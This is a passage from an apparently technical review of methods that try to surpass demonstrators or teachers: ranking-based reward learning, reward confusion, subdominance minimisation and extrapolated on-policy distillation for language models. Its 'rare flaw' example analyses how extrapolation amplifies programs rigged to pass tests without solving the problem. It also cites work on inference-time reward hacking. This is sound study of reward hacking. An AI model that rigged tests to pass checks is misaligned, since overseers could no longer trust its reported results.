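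D-REX needs almost no information beyond the demonstrations, though Brown and colleagues describe it as needing none. On Atari, they also added a few runs in which the agent did nothing and ranked them last. Without these runs, agents sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards. The method's assumption that random behaviour is bad is also outside information, but it holds for almost any task, so the method applies widely.

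### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which optimizing a learned reward must beat the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Let $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ be its largest error in any situation. Let $\epsilon_\Phi$ be the largest difference, over all features, between the discounted totals of the learned policy and those of the truly optimal policy. The learner beats the demonstrations' average return if

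$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum, and the right side is a limit on the learner's shortfall. The limit's first term covers the difference in feature totals. The second covers errors in the reward, which at every step can favour the learned policy and count against the optimal one.

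If $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward error is 0.05 and $\epsilon_\Phi = 0.5$, the right side is $0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5$. If the optimal policy earns 9 and the demonstrator earns 7, the demonstrator's shortfall of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the learner is certain to do better. If the demonstrator earns 8, its shortfall is only 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the learner might earn as little as 7.5. Guaranteeing an improvement on that demonstrator with the same $\epsilon_\Phi$ would require a reward error below 0.025.

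So the guarantee requires a sufficiently bad demonstrator, and a better demonstrator requires a more accurate reward. The T-REX experiments used very weak demonstrations. Brown and colleagues compare them with the demonstrations in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which also used thousands of preference judgements. The demonstrations in the 2018 study scored 38 times higher on average, and its learner beat the best one in only three of nine games. In Beam Rider, the best demonstration in that study scored 19,844, almost six times the score T-REX reached when it surpassed its own best demonstration. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that good demonstrators are harder to beat.

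The theorem is also hard to apply in advance. Checking its condition requires the optimal policy and the true reward, and anyone who had those wouldn't need to learn from demonstrations. The error term covers every situation, including ones that no demonstration reached, where a learned reward is likely to be least accurate. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can still beat its demonstrator without meeting it.

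### How much a ranking narrows down the reward

The theorem applies to any learned reward. Brown and colleagues argue separately that rankings should make the reward more accurate. Under their Proposition 1, a reward can make the expert's policy optimal while missing large differences between other policies. For example, suppose three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and −100, and the expert always takes the first. A learned reward of 1, 0 and 0 also makes the first action optimal, but if that action becomes unavailable, the learner has no reason to choose the second over the third. Ranking one example of each action rules out that reward.

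Proposition 2 compares the rewards that remain possible given a complete ranking of policies with those that remain possible given only the best policy. If policy A ranks above policy B, the true weights must satisfy $w \cdot (\Phi_A - \Phi_B) \ge 0$, where $\Phi$ stands for a policy's feature totals. This inequality limits the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. Knowing only the best policy gives one such inequality for each alternative. A complete ranking adds the inequalities between the alternatives, so the volume of weights that remain, which Brown and colleagues call the reward ambiguity, can't be larger than when only the best policy is known.

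Corollary 1 estimates how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. A random half-space removes about half of the remaining candidates, so removing $x$ percent of them takes

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

random constraints. For 99% this is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, so seven comparisons should be enough.

Real rankings are much less informative than this. Many comparisons are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Among twelve ranked runs, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. Demonstrations also tend to differ in the same few ways. Suppose three runs have feature totals of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), from worst to best. Every comparison gives the same constraint, $w_1 + w_2 > 0$, which leaves half of the possible weights however many such runs there are. The remaining weights include $w = (-0.3, 0.7)$, which penalizes the first feature even if only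 that feature matters.

Removing 99% of the volume of possible rewards may still leave the true reward largely undetermined. With 1,000 features, seven comparisons restrict the weights along at most seven directions, leaving at least 993 unrestricted. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible, so they use noise to produce a wide variety of runs instead. The corollary is best understood as showing how informative varied comparisons can be, and it doesn't give the number of comparisons a practical method needs.

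### Does more noise always make a policy worse?

D-REX depends on noisier runs being worse, so that the noise level ranks them correctly. Brown and colleagues show that if a clone chooses the best action with probability $\beta$, adding noise $\epsilon$ raises its expected mistakes over $T$ steps to about $T(1 - \beta(1-\epsilon))$. With $\beta = 0.6$ and 100 steps, the clone makes 40 mistakes without noise, 70 at half noise and 100 at full noise. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere. In their experiments, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

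The order of individual runs is less reliable. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the damage depends on whether the noise falls at a critical moment. For example, a single random step at the edge of a cliff is worse than fifty in an open field. For the simulated robots, D-REX reduces this problem by discarding pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3.

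Chen and colleagues also object that random noise doesn't cover all the ways to do a task badly. This seems the more serious problem, because a demonstrator's consistent faults aren't random. Suppose a driver always takes an unnecessarily long route. The clone takes it too, and adding noise makes it take that route less often. The runs with the long route therefore rank highest, and the fitted reward may favor that route. Ranking runs by noise can help a learner become more precise than its demonstrator, but not correct the demonstrator's consistent mistakes about what to do.

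Even a correct ranking leaves out how much worse each run is. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three noise levels, the D-REX loss puts the middle run's return exactly halfway between the other two, whether the levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. In ten simulated environments, they found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, usually with a steep drop somewhere in the middle. This curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the D-REX assumption.

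Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) starts with adversarial imitation, which produces both a policy and a rough reward. It adds different amounts of noise to the policy, uses the rough reward to estimate the return at each noise level, and fits an S-shaped curve to those estimates. It then trains a new reward to reproduce the curve's values, so the new reward reflects how much the return drops as noise increases, as well as the ranking of the noise levels.

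| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both D-REX and SSRR, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards and used the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a real user couldn't do. The S-shaped curve also explains only part of SSRR's advantage. On Hopper, D-REX's reward had a correlation of about zero with the true reward when trained on D-REX's own noisy runs, and 0.88 when trained on runs from SSRR's improved imitation step. SSRR's reward reached 0.94 with the same runs. The curve mattered far more on Ant, where the correlations on identical data were 0.20 for D-REX and 0.97 for SSRR.

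They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five deliberately weak human demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations, and it succeeded 75% of the time.

### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

A reward can reproduce a ranking without capturing the reason for it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this under favourable conditions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated runs by adding noise to an expert policy, labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward, and gave the reward network every feature it needed. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

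| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak reinforcement learning doesn't explain these failures, because the optimizer did find policies that scored well. On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it higher than the good one. In the feeding task's recorded runs, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so signed distance to the mouth was almost as good a guide as actual distance. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the person's head.

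*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

One remedy is to remove features that shouldn't matter. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that Tien and colleagues removed. T-REX and D-REX similarly hide the score and the number of remaining lives from the reward network. But someone has to know which features are irrelevant, which is the kind of knowledge rankings were supposed to replace. Checking the reward on held-out pairs doesn't solve the problem either, since higher accuracy sometimes came with a worse policy.

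Optimization makes these errors more harmful because it moves the learner away from the behaviour that people or programs ranked. In the reaching task, the network correctly ranked a robot that folded its arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a robot that folded its arm and spun very fast above both. Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features made the learned policy move much farther from the reward's training data.

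Brown and colleagues tested the rewards learned by T-REX and D-REX on runs much better than any demonstration, and in many games the predicted and true returns still rose together. This is good evidence that a reward learned from rankings can extrapolate, but those better runs came from agents trained on the true reward. Training an agent on the learned reward is a harder test, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that a normal agent would never produce.

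A learner must do something its demonstrators didn't do to surpass them, so keeping it close to the ranked behaviour would again limit it to their performance. Tien and colleagues recommend a more promising approach, which is to keep asking for comparisons as the learner improves. When the robot starts spinning, someone can rank the spinning below reaching the target, and the next version of the reward can correct the mistake. This takes more human effort and works only while people can tell which of two new behaviours is better.

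### Beating each demonstration on every feature

A learner can try to beat each demonstration directly, instead of fitting a reward and relying on it to extrapolate. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a designer knows a list of cost features, such as time and jerkiness, for which less is always better. Beating a demonstration on every feature guarantees a better result even if each demonstrator weighed the features differently. The method uses the same kind of knowledge as Syed and Schapire's, but it compares the learner with each demonstration rather than with the average.

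Beating every demonstration on every feature is often impossible, so the method minimizes how far the learner falls short. For a learner's run $\xi$ and a demonstration $\tilde\xi$, one version of this shortfall, called the subdominance, is

$$\sum_k \max\!\left(0,\; \alpha_k\left(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\right) + 1\right),$$

where $f_k$ is the cost on feature $k$ and $\alpha_k$ sets how large a lead the learner needs. Suppose each $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the learner's costs are 3 and 5. A demonstration with costs of 6 and 4 contributes 0 for the first feature and 2 for the second. A poor demonstration with costs of 9 and 8 contributes nothing, because the learner already beats it comfortably on both. Bad demonstrations therefore have little influence, whereas in feature matching they drag down the average.

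Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target. The learned movements beat 78% of held-out human movements on every feature, compared with 50% for a standard method that fits a reward to the average demonstration. Removing slow demonstrations from the training data raised the standard method's result to 72%. Ziebart and colleagues use "superhuman" in the modest sense of beating a human demonstration on every feature. Still, the demonstrations came from people, whereas much of the evidence for T-REX and D-REX comes from demonstrations by partly trained agents.

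They also prove that the share of new demonstrations the learner beats is, on average, at least the share of training demonstrations it beat by the required margin. If it beat 170 of 200 training demonstrations by that margin, it should beat at least 85% of new ones on average. Like the guarantee for feature matching, this bound covers only the listed features.

The 2022 method still learns a cost function and then finds the best behaviour under it. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, drop that step and use subdominance as the signal for reinforcement learning. They assume that people often aim for behaviour that is good enough, such as landing a simulated spacecraft without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky. A learner that beats a demonstration on every cost feature must also meet the demonstrator's standard, even though nobody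 has stated it. The method can also compare short portions of a run, so it can learn from a good landing at the end of a bad flight. Shah and colleagues report that it produced acceptable behaviour much more often than earlier imitation methods, with competitive true returns.

The penalty falls to zero once the learner beats every demonstration by a given margin. Training then stops pushing the learner further past its demonstrators. This limits how much it improves, but should also make extreme behaviour like the spinning robot arm less likely than with a reward that can always go higher.

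## What happens when the matching reward is scaled up?

If a teacher's training worked, the teacher is better than its earlier checkpoint, and the differences between them show the direction of improvement. Ordinary distillation doesn't use those differences. Its optimum is the teacher itself, because its objective gives a reward and a penalty equal weight, which is the fourth premise of the cap argument. Giving the reward more weight moves the optimum past the teacher.

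### Adding a comparison policy

For a given prompt, let $S(y)$, $T(y)$ and $C(y)$ be the probabilities that the student, the teacher and a third policy give to response $y$. The third policy is the comparison policy, usually the checkpoint from before the teacher's own training. On-policy distillation maximizes the average of $\log T(y) - \log S(y)$ over the student's responses. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues add and subtract $\log C(y)$, which changes nothing:

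$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log \frac{T(y)}{C(y)} - \log \frac{S(y)}{C(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log \frac{T(y)}{C(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, C).$$

The first term on the right is the log-ratio reward, which rewards the student for responses that the teacher gives a higher probability than the comparison policy does. The second is a penalty for drifting from the comparison policy. Suppose the teacher gives a response a probability of 0.6, the comparison policy 0.3 and the student 0.5. The reward is $\log 2 = 0.69$, the penalty is $\log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51$, and the difference is 0.18, or $\log(0.6/0.5)$. The comparison policy's probability cancels, so any policy can serve as the comparison as long as it gives a positive probability to everything the student writes.

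Written this way, distillation is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward and the penalty both have a weight of 1. Yang and colleagues replace the reward's weight with an extrapolation coefficient $\lambda$:

$$J_\lambda = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log \frac{T(y)}{C(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, C).$$

### The new optimum

Collecting the logarithms turns this objective back into a single KL divergence:

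$$J_\lambda = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, \pi_\lambda), \qquad \pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, C(y)\left(\frac{T(y)}{C(y)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It doesn't depend on the student, so the best student has zero divergence from $\pi_\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, $\pi_\lambda$ is the comparison policy, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the teacher. Values in between blend the two, which Yang and colleagues call reward interpolation. Values above 1 give reward extrapolation.

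When there is one correct response and one wrong one, each increase of 1 in $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of the correct response by the same factor. Suppose the comparison policy is right half the time and the teacher 80% of the time, so the teacher's training raised the odds from 1 to 4. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the odds are 2, and the student is right 67% of the time. It is right 85% of the time at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 94% of the time at $\lambda = 2$, where the odds are 16. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the student's accuracy wherever training made the teacher worse. If the comparison policy is right 80% of the time and the teacher only 50%, a student at $\lambda = 2$ is right 20% of the time.

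*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the teacher as a direction as well as a destination. This is easiest to picture in image generators that build an image through many small random steps. *GFD-OPD* (2026) shows that if each step follows a bell curve of fixed width, the extrapolated target for that step is a bell curve of the same width, centred on the line through the comparison policy's centre and the teacher's. If those centres are at 1 and 3 respectively, $\lambda = 1.5$ puts the target's centre at 4.

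Sharpening is the special case in which the comparison policy gives every response the same probability. $C(y)$ is then a constant, and $\pi_\lambda$ is the power distribution with $\alpha = \lambda$. Sharpening favours responses that the teacher finds likely, while extrapolating from a real checkpoint favours those that became likelier during the teacher's training. Suppose training raised the teacher's chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 20%, and its wrong attempts all give the same answer. Sharpening with $\alpha = 2$ lowers the 20% to 6%, because the wrong answer is still more likely. Extrapolating with $\lambda = 2$ raises the 20% to 54%.

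### The teacher's own reward

A large log-ratio means only that the teacher writes a response more often than the comparison policy does. The case for amplifying it comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose the teacher started as the comparison policy and then trained on a reward $r(y)$, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from its starting point. If that training reached its optimum, then

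$$T(y) = \frac{1}{Z'}\, C(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(y) = \beta \log \frac{T(y)}{C(y)} + \beta \log Z',$$

where $Z'$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The log-ratio is therefore the teacher's reward up to a scale and a constant.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this relation to train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, without first fitting a separate reward model. The paper calls $\beta \log(T/C)$ the implicit reward. The unknown constant $\beta \log Z'$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Two reward functions that differ only by such a constant also have the same optimal policy.

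Substituting this teacher into the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives a policy proportional to $C(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$. The teacher's training would have reached the same policy with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 2$ has the same effect as halving the penalty. In this ideal case, extrapolation continues the teacher's training in the same direction without recomputing the original reward.

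Real teachers can be far from this ideal. Yang and colleagues point out that the teacher needn't come from the comparison policy, and the two can even be models of different sizes. In that case the log-ratio still measures how they differ, but it isn't necessarily a reward that any model was trained on. Even a teacher that did come from the comparison policy may have stopped training before reaching the optimum.

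*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan et al., 2026) proves that an ideal policy update multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. If the teacher trained on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its log-ratios should therefore take only two values for each prompt. We can check this. If the log-ratios vary widely among the wrong answers, they must reflect something besides correctness, and extrapolation will amplify that too.

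### When a larger λ helps

Let $R(y)$ be the true reward, the one we care about, and let $g(y)$ be the log-ratio $\log(T(y)/C(y))$. As $\lambda$ increases, $\log \pi_\lambda(y)$ changes at a rate of $g(y)$ minus the average of $g$ over the responses that $\pi_\lambda$ currently writes. Responses with above-average log-ratios become likelier, and the others become less likely. The expected true reward therefore changes at the rate

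$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R\,g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[R]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(R, g).$$

The covariance is positive when better responses tend to have higher log-ratios. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the same rule for optimizing any imperfect score: if the covariance is negative, the score can keep rising while true performance falls. When the true reward is success or failure, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average log-ratio of correct responses and that of wrong ones, where $p$ is the success rate. This is the formula for sharpening, with log-ratios in place of log-probabilities.

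If the true reward is the one the teacher optimized, $g$ is $r/\beta$ plus a constant, and the covariance becomes $\operatorname{Var}(r)/\beta$. *DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for its version of the method, which is applied to image generators. A variance is never negative, so increasing $\lambda$ can't lower the average reward. The gains stop only when all of the student's responses earn the same reward.

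For any other true reward, it matters that the covariance is taken over $\pi_\lambda$'s responses, which change as $\lambda$ grows. A positive covariance over the teacher's responses guarantees only that a small enough step beyond the teacher will help. In a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), optimizing a proxy reward produced a policy that stopped cars indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a proxy could agree well with the true reward on human driving and still give that policy far too high a reward.

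### A rare flaw

Suppose a model writes programs, and each program is either correct, wrong, or rigged to pass the tests without solving the problem. The comparison policy writes a correct program 30% of the time, a wrong one 69.9% of the time and a rigged one 0.1% of the time. Training moved the teacher to 60%, 38% and 2%. The ratios $T/C$ are then 2 for correct programs, 0.54 for wrong ones and 20 for rigged ones. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives these shares:

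| $\lambda$ | Correct | Wrong | Rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (comparison policy) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| 1 (teacher) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

At first, the student gains because correct programs replace wrong ones. But rigged programs have the highest ratio, so they grow fastest and eventually displace the correct ones. With a true reward of 1 for correct programs and 0 for the rest, the covariance is +0.27 at $\lambda = 1$ and −0.24 at $\lambda = 2$. The share of correct programs peaks at just over 0.70, near $\lambda = 1.66$. The average log-ratio keeps rising, from 0.24 at the teacher to 1.05 at $\lambda = 2$ and 2.43 at $\lambda = 3$, so it doesn't show this decline.

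If the rare programs were brilliant solutions instead, the log-ratio would be the same, but the student would improve on the teacher. It would write a good program 89% of the time at $\lambda = 2$, compared with the teacher's 62%.

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that the total gain from this kind of reweighting equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between the true reward and the factor by which each response's probability changes. So a developer could try to predict the outcome before training by sampling programs from the teacher, checking them, and weighting each one by $(T/C)^{\lambda-1}$. With 20 samples, though, there is a 67% chance that none of them is rigged. The developer would then typically predict that 96% of programs will be correct at $\lambda = 3$, when the real figure is 23%.

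*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) proves that an error in the log-ratio can do this kind of damage even when it is tiny on average. Suppose the log-ratio is too high by 9.2 on outputs that the teacher writes once in 10,000 times, and correct everywhere else. The mean squared error over the teacher's outputs is less than 0.01, but at $\lambda = 2$ those rare outputs could take up half of the student's probability. *REOPD* (2026) raises the related concern that using one $\lambda$ for every token can amplify extreme peaks in the log-ratio.

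Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the same rise and fall in methods that select responses using an imperfect reward. They call the peak the hacking threshold and state a theorem under which the true reward changes direction at most once. That limit seems too strong for scaling a log-ratio, because the number of changes depends on how many kinds of response there are. If the example included a fourth kind of program, a correct one that the comparison policy writes 1.6 times in a million and the teacher writes 100 times as often, the share of correct programs would still peak at about 0.70 and fall to just under a third, but it would then climb to 0.83 at $\lambda = 5$. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't be sure that it is the only one, although extrapolating that far based on such a rare response would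 be reckless.

### Whole responses and single tokens

So far, $\pi_\lambda$ has been a distribution over whole responses. In practice, Yang and colleagues score each token separately, as most distillation work does. The teacher is the optimum of both versions at $\lambda = 1$, but they differ at other values of $\lambda$.

Scaling whole responses can make them much longer than scaling each token separately. Suppose that after every token the comparison policy has a 2% chance of stopping and the teacher a 0.5% chance, so their responses average 50 and 200 tokens. At $\lambda = 1.25$, scaling each token separately gives an average of about 280 tokens, while scaling whole responses gives about 820. Above roughly $\lambda = 1.33$ in this example, the whole-response version has no optimum. Every extra token multiplies a response's weight by more than 1, so the weights don't have a finite sum,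 and the student does best by writing until it hits a length limit. Lin and colleagues assume that this sum, $Z$, is finite, which rules this case out.

Scaling each token separately has its own justification. Fang, Wang and Pei note that if the teacher is the optimum of KL-penalized training, a token's log-ratio is proportional to the value of choosing that token, minus a constant that depends only on the text so far. This value includes the expected reward from continuing as the teacher would, so tokens with high log-ratios lead to better results if the teacher finishes the response. However, the student will finish it, and at a large $\lambda$ it may continue quite differently from the teacher.

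### The choice of comparison policy

The comparison policy is irrelevant at $\lambda = 1$, but not at any other value. Yang and colleagues show this by rewriting the objective around the teacher:

$$J_\lambda = (\lambda - 1)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log \frac{T(y)}{C(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, T).$$

Scaling up the matching reward amounts to ordinary distillation plus an extra reward. In the version that *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* uses as a baseline, $\lambda = 1.25$ adds a quarter of the log-ratio to the usual reward for each token. If the teacher and the student both give a token a probability of 0.6, ordinary distillation gives it zero reward. If the comparison policy gives that token a probability of 0.3, the extra reward is $0.25 \log 2 \approx 0.17$, which encourages the student to raise the token's probability above 0.6.

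A developer distilling a large teacher into a small student could use either the student's starting checkpoint or the teacher's own earlier checkpoint as the comparison policy. Suppose the teacher opens half of its answers with a certain phrase, both before and after reinforcement learning, and the student does so 1% of the time. If the comparison policy is the teacher's earlier checkpoint, the phrase has a ratio of 1, and extrapolation leaves it at 50%. The ratio rises to 50 if the student's checkpoint is used instead, and $\lambda = 1.25$ then raises the phrase's frequency to 76%, even though it is unrelated to what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues prefer the teacher's earlier checkpoint for this reason, but developers don't always have access to it, and running a second large model takes more compute.

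A worse comparison policy can also strengthen extrapolation. Lin and colleagues consider a family of policies that differ only in how strongly they favour a reward, with the pretrained model at 0 and the teacher at 1. If the comparison policy is at $\rho$, the student's target is at $1 + (\lambda - 1)(1 - \rho)$. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the target is at 1.25 if the comparison policy is the pretrained model, and at 1.375 if it is a deliberately damaged model at −0.5. They damage the model by adding noise or storing its weights less precisely. The formula assumes that the damage changes only how strongly the model favours the reward. If it also introduces artefacts, the log-ratio will reward the student for avoiding them.

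The extra reward also makes training noisier. When a student matches its teacher exactly, the ordinary distillation reward is zero for every token it samples. Li and colleagues show that the extrapolated part of the reward still varies from token to token at that point, with a variance proportional to $(\lambda - 1)^2$. This noise is a problem while the student is moving past the teacher, but it disappears at the new optimum. Once the student matches the extrapolated target at a given position in the text, every token it could write there earns the same total reward.

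### Responses with zero probability

If the teacher gives a response zero probability, so does $\pi_\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ above 0. If only the comparison policy gives it zero probability, the log-ratio is infinite. Lin and colleagues' proof avoids this case by considering only students whose responses the comparison policy could also produce. Under that restriction, no $\lambda$ above 0 can add a response that has zero probability under either model.

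Language models give almost every text some probability, so in practice this limits how fast rare responses can become more common. Suppose the comparison policy produces a certain solution once in a million attempts and the teacher once in 10,000. If $Z$ is close to 1, a student at $\lambda = 2$ produces it about once in 100. The chance of finding the solution within 100 attempts is then 63% for the student and 1% for the teacher, a large gain in coverage. But extrapolation only helps with solutions that the teacher's training had already made more likely. If that training had left this one at one in a million, its log-ratio would be zero and the student would produce it no more often than the teacher.

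### Whether this is still distribution matching

Mathematically, the scaled objective is still a matching objective. It equals a constant minus the student's reverse KL divergence from $\pi_\lambda$, so the proof of the cap applies with $\pi_\lambda$ in place of the teacher. A student that fully maximizes the objective performs exactly as well as $\pi_\lambda$. Unlike the teacher, $\pi_\lambda$ is a constructed target, and no model behaves like it before the student is trained.

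Much other training can also be described as distribution matching. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an implicit target distribution over whole responses, which stays fixed during training. Huang, Yan and colleagues describe even plain outcome-based reinforcement learning as matching. Its target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses, so the target changes as the model learns. If the term covers all of these methods, we can infer little about how good the student can become from the label "distribution-matching" alone.

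Under the original cap, the target was an existing policy, so a developer could test the teacher before distillation and know how well a perfect student would perform. Fang, Wang and Pei similarly argue for limiting the target's distance from the teacher, because people can observe and evaluate the teacher, while a more distant target depends more on the extrapolation being right.

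## Do scaled-up rewards beat the teacher in experiments?

Yang and colleagues introduced the extrapolation coefficient in February 2026 and reported that a student trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ beat its teacher in mathematics by two points. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tried the same method on four pairs of models, and all four students scored below their teachers. The conflict probably comes more from how the two groups trained their students than from whether the extrapolated target is better than the teacher.

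### The original result

Yang and colleagues call distillation with $\lambda$ above 1 ExOPD. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, set to answer without long reasoning first. To make a mathematics teacher, they trained a copy of the model for 500 steps using reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. They then distilled that teacher back into the original model, which also served as the comparison policy. The scores below are average percentages over four 30-problem competitions.

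| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 |
| Student, ordinary distillation ($\lambda = 1$) | 46.5 |
| Student, ExOPD ($\lambda = 1.25$) | 48.0 |

With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the students' accuracy and answer length fell between those of the original model and the teacher. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and scores could drop. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student was being optimized toward tokens whose log-ratios were inflated by some bias.

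ExOPD also outscored a programming teacher, 62.1 to 61.2. A single student distilled from both teachers beat each one in its own subject, scoring 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming.

The row with 100 more steps addresses the objection that the teacher hadn't finished training. One step used 1,024 responses in both kinds of training, so ExOPD gained more over the original teacher than the extra training did, with half as many responses. But the teacher could still improve a lot. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, a mathematics teacher reached 51.9, compared with the ExOPD student's 48.0, and ExOPD from that stronger teacher gave 52.2, a gain of only 0.3. In programming the gain was 1.2. In mathematics, then, extrapolation seems to be partly a faster way to get improvements that more reinforcement learning would also have produced.

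### Two points on 120 problems

A two-point lead on 120 problems means solving 2.4 more of them on average. Each model made 3,840 attempts, 32 per problem, so random variation between attempts gives the difference between two models a standard error of at most about 1.1 points. Random variation in training could add to this error, and Yang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

*REOPD* nearly repeats the experiment. Its mathematics teacher has the same four competition scores, to one decimal place, and its students trained for the same number of steps on the same number of responses. Ordinary distillation scored 46.3 and ExOPD 47.5. Another run, with the extrapolation set to zero, is equivalent to ordinary distillation and scored 46.5. Across the two groups, three runs of ordinary distillation scored between 46.3 and 46.5 and two runs of ExOPD scored 47.5 and 48.0, so the difference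 is probably not due to luck in training.

Both groups used the same 120 problems, though, so their agreement is weak evidence of how large the gain would be on others. Yang and colleagues also chose $\lambda = 1.25$ after seeing scores on these benchmarks, which would inflate the gain a little. *REOPD* did not reproduce the programming result. There, ExOPD with $\lambda = 1.25$ scored 61.7, below both ordinary distillation (62.6) and the teacher (63.5).

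### Larger teachers

ExOPD beats the teacher only when the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, the 4B student scored 42.6 after ordinary distillation and 45.3 after ExOPD. For a 1.7B student, the two scores were 23.1 and 25.4. These gains over ordinary distillation are as large as ExOPD's gain over the same-sized teacher, but both students still scored far below the larger teacher.

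Two later papers, *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) and one by Fang, Zhong and colleagues, ran ExOPD as a baseline for their own methods. These papers and Yang and colleagues' two students give ten pairings in which the teacher was not a copy of the student. ExOPD beat ordinary distillation in eight of them and never beat the teacher. It lost to the teacher by large margins, scoring 44.4 against the teacher's 50.7 when the teacher came from another model family, and 33.8 against 38.9 when the teacher's earlier checkpoint wasn't available as a comparison policy. A missing checkpoint can't fully explain the losses, because Yang and colleagues used the student's own checkpoint in its place and still saw gains.

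### Four pairs where extrapolation failed

Li and colleagues' experiment should have suited ExOPD, since each student started from the checkpoint its teacher had before reinforcement learning. They averaged scores over three sets of competition problems and, for the trained students, over three training runs. The last column shows results for their own method, RIDE.

| Model | Student at start | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | RIDE |
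|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
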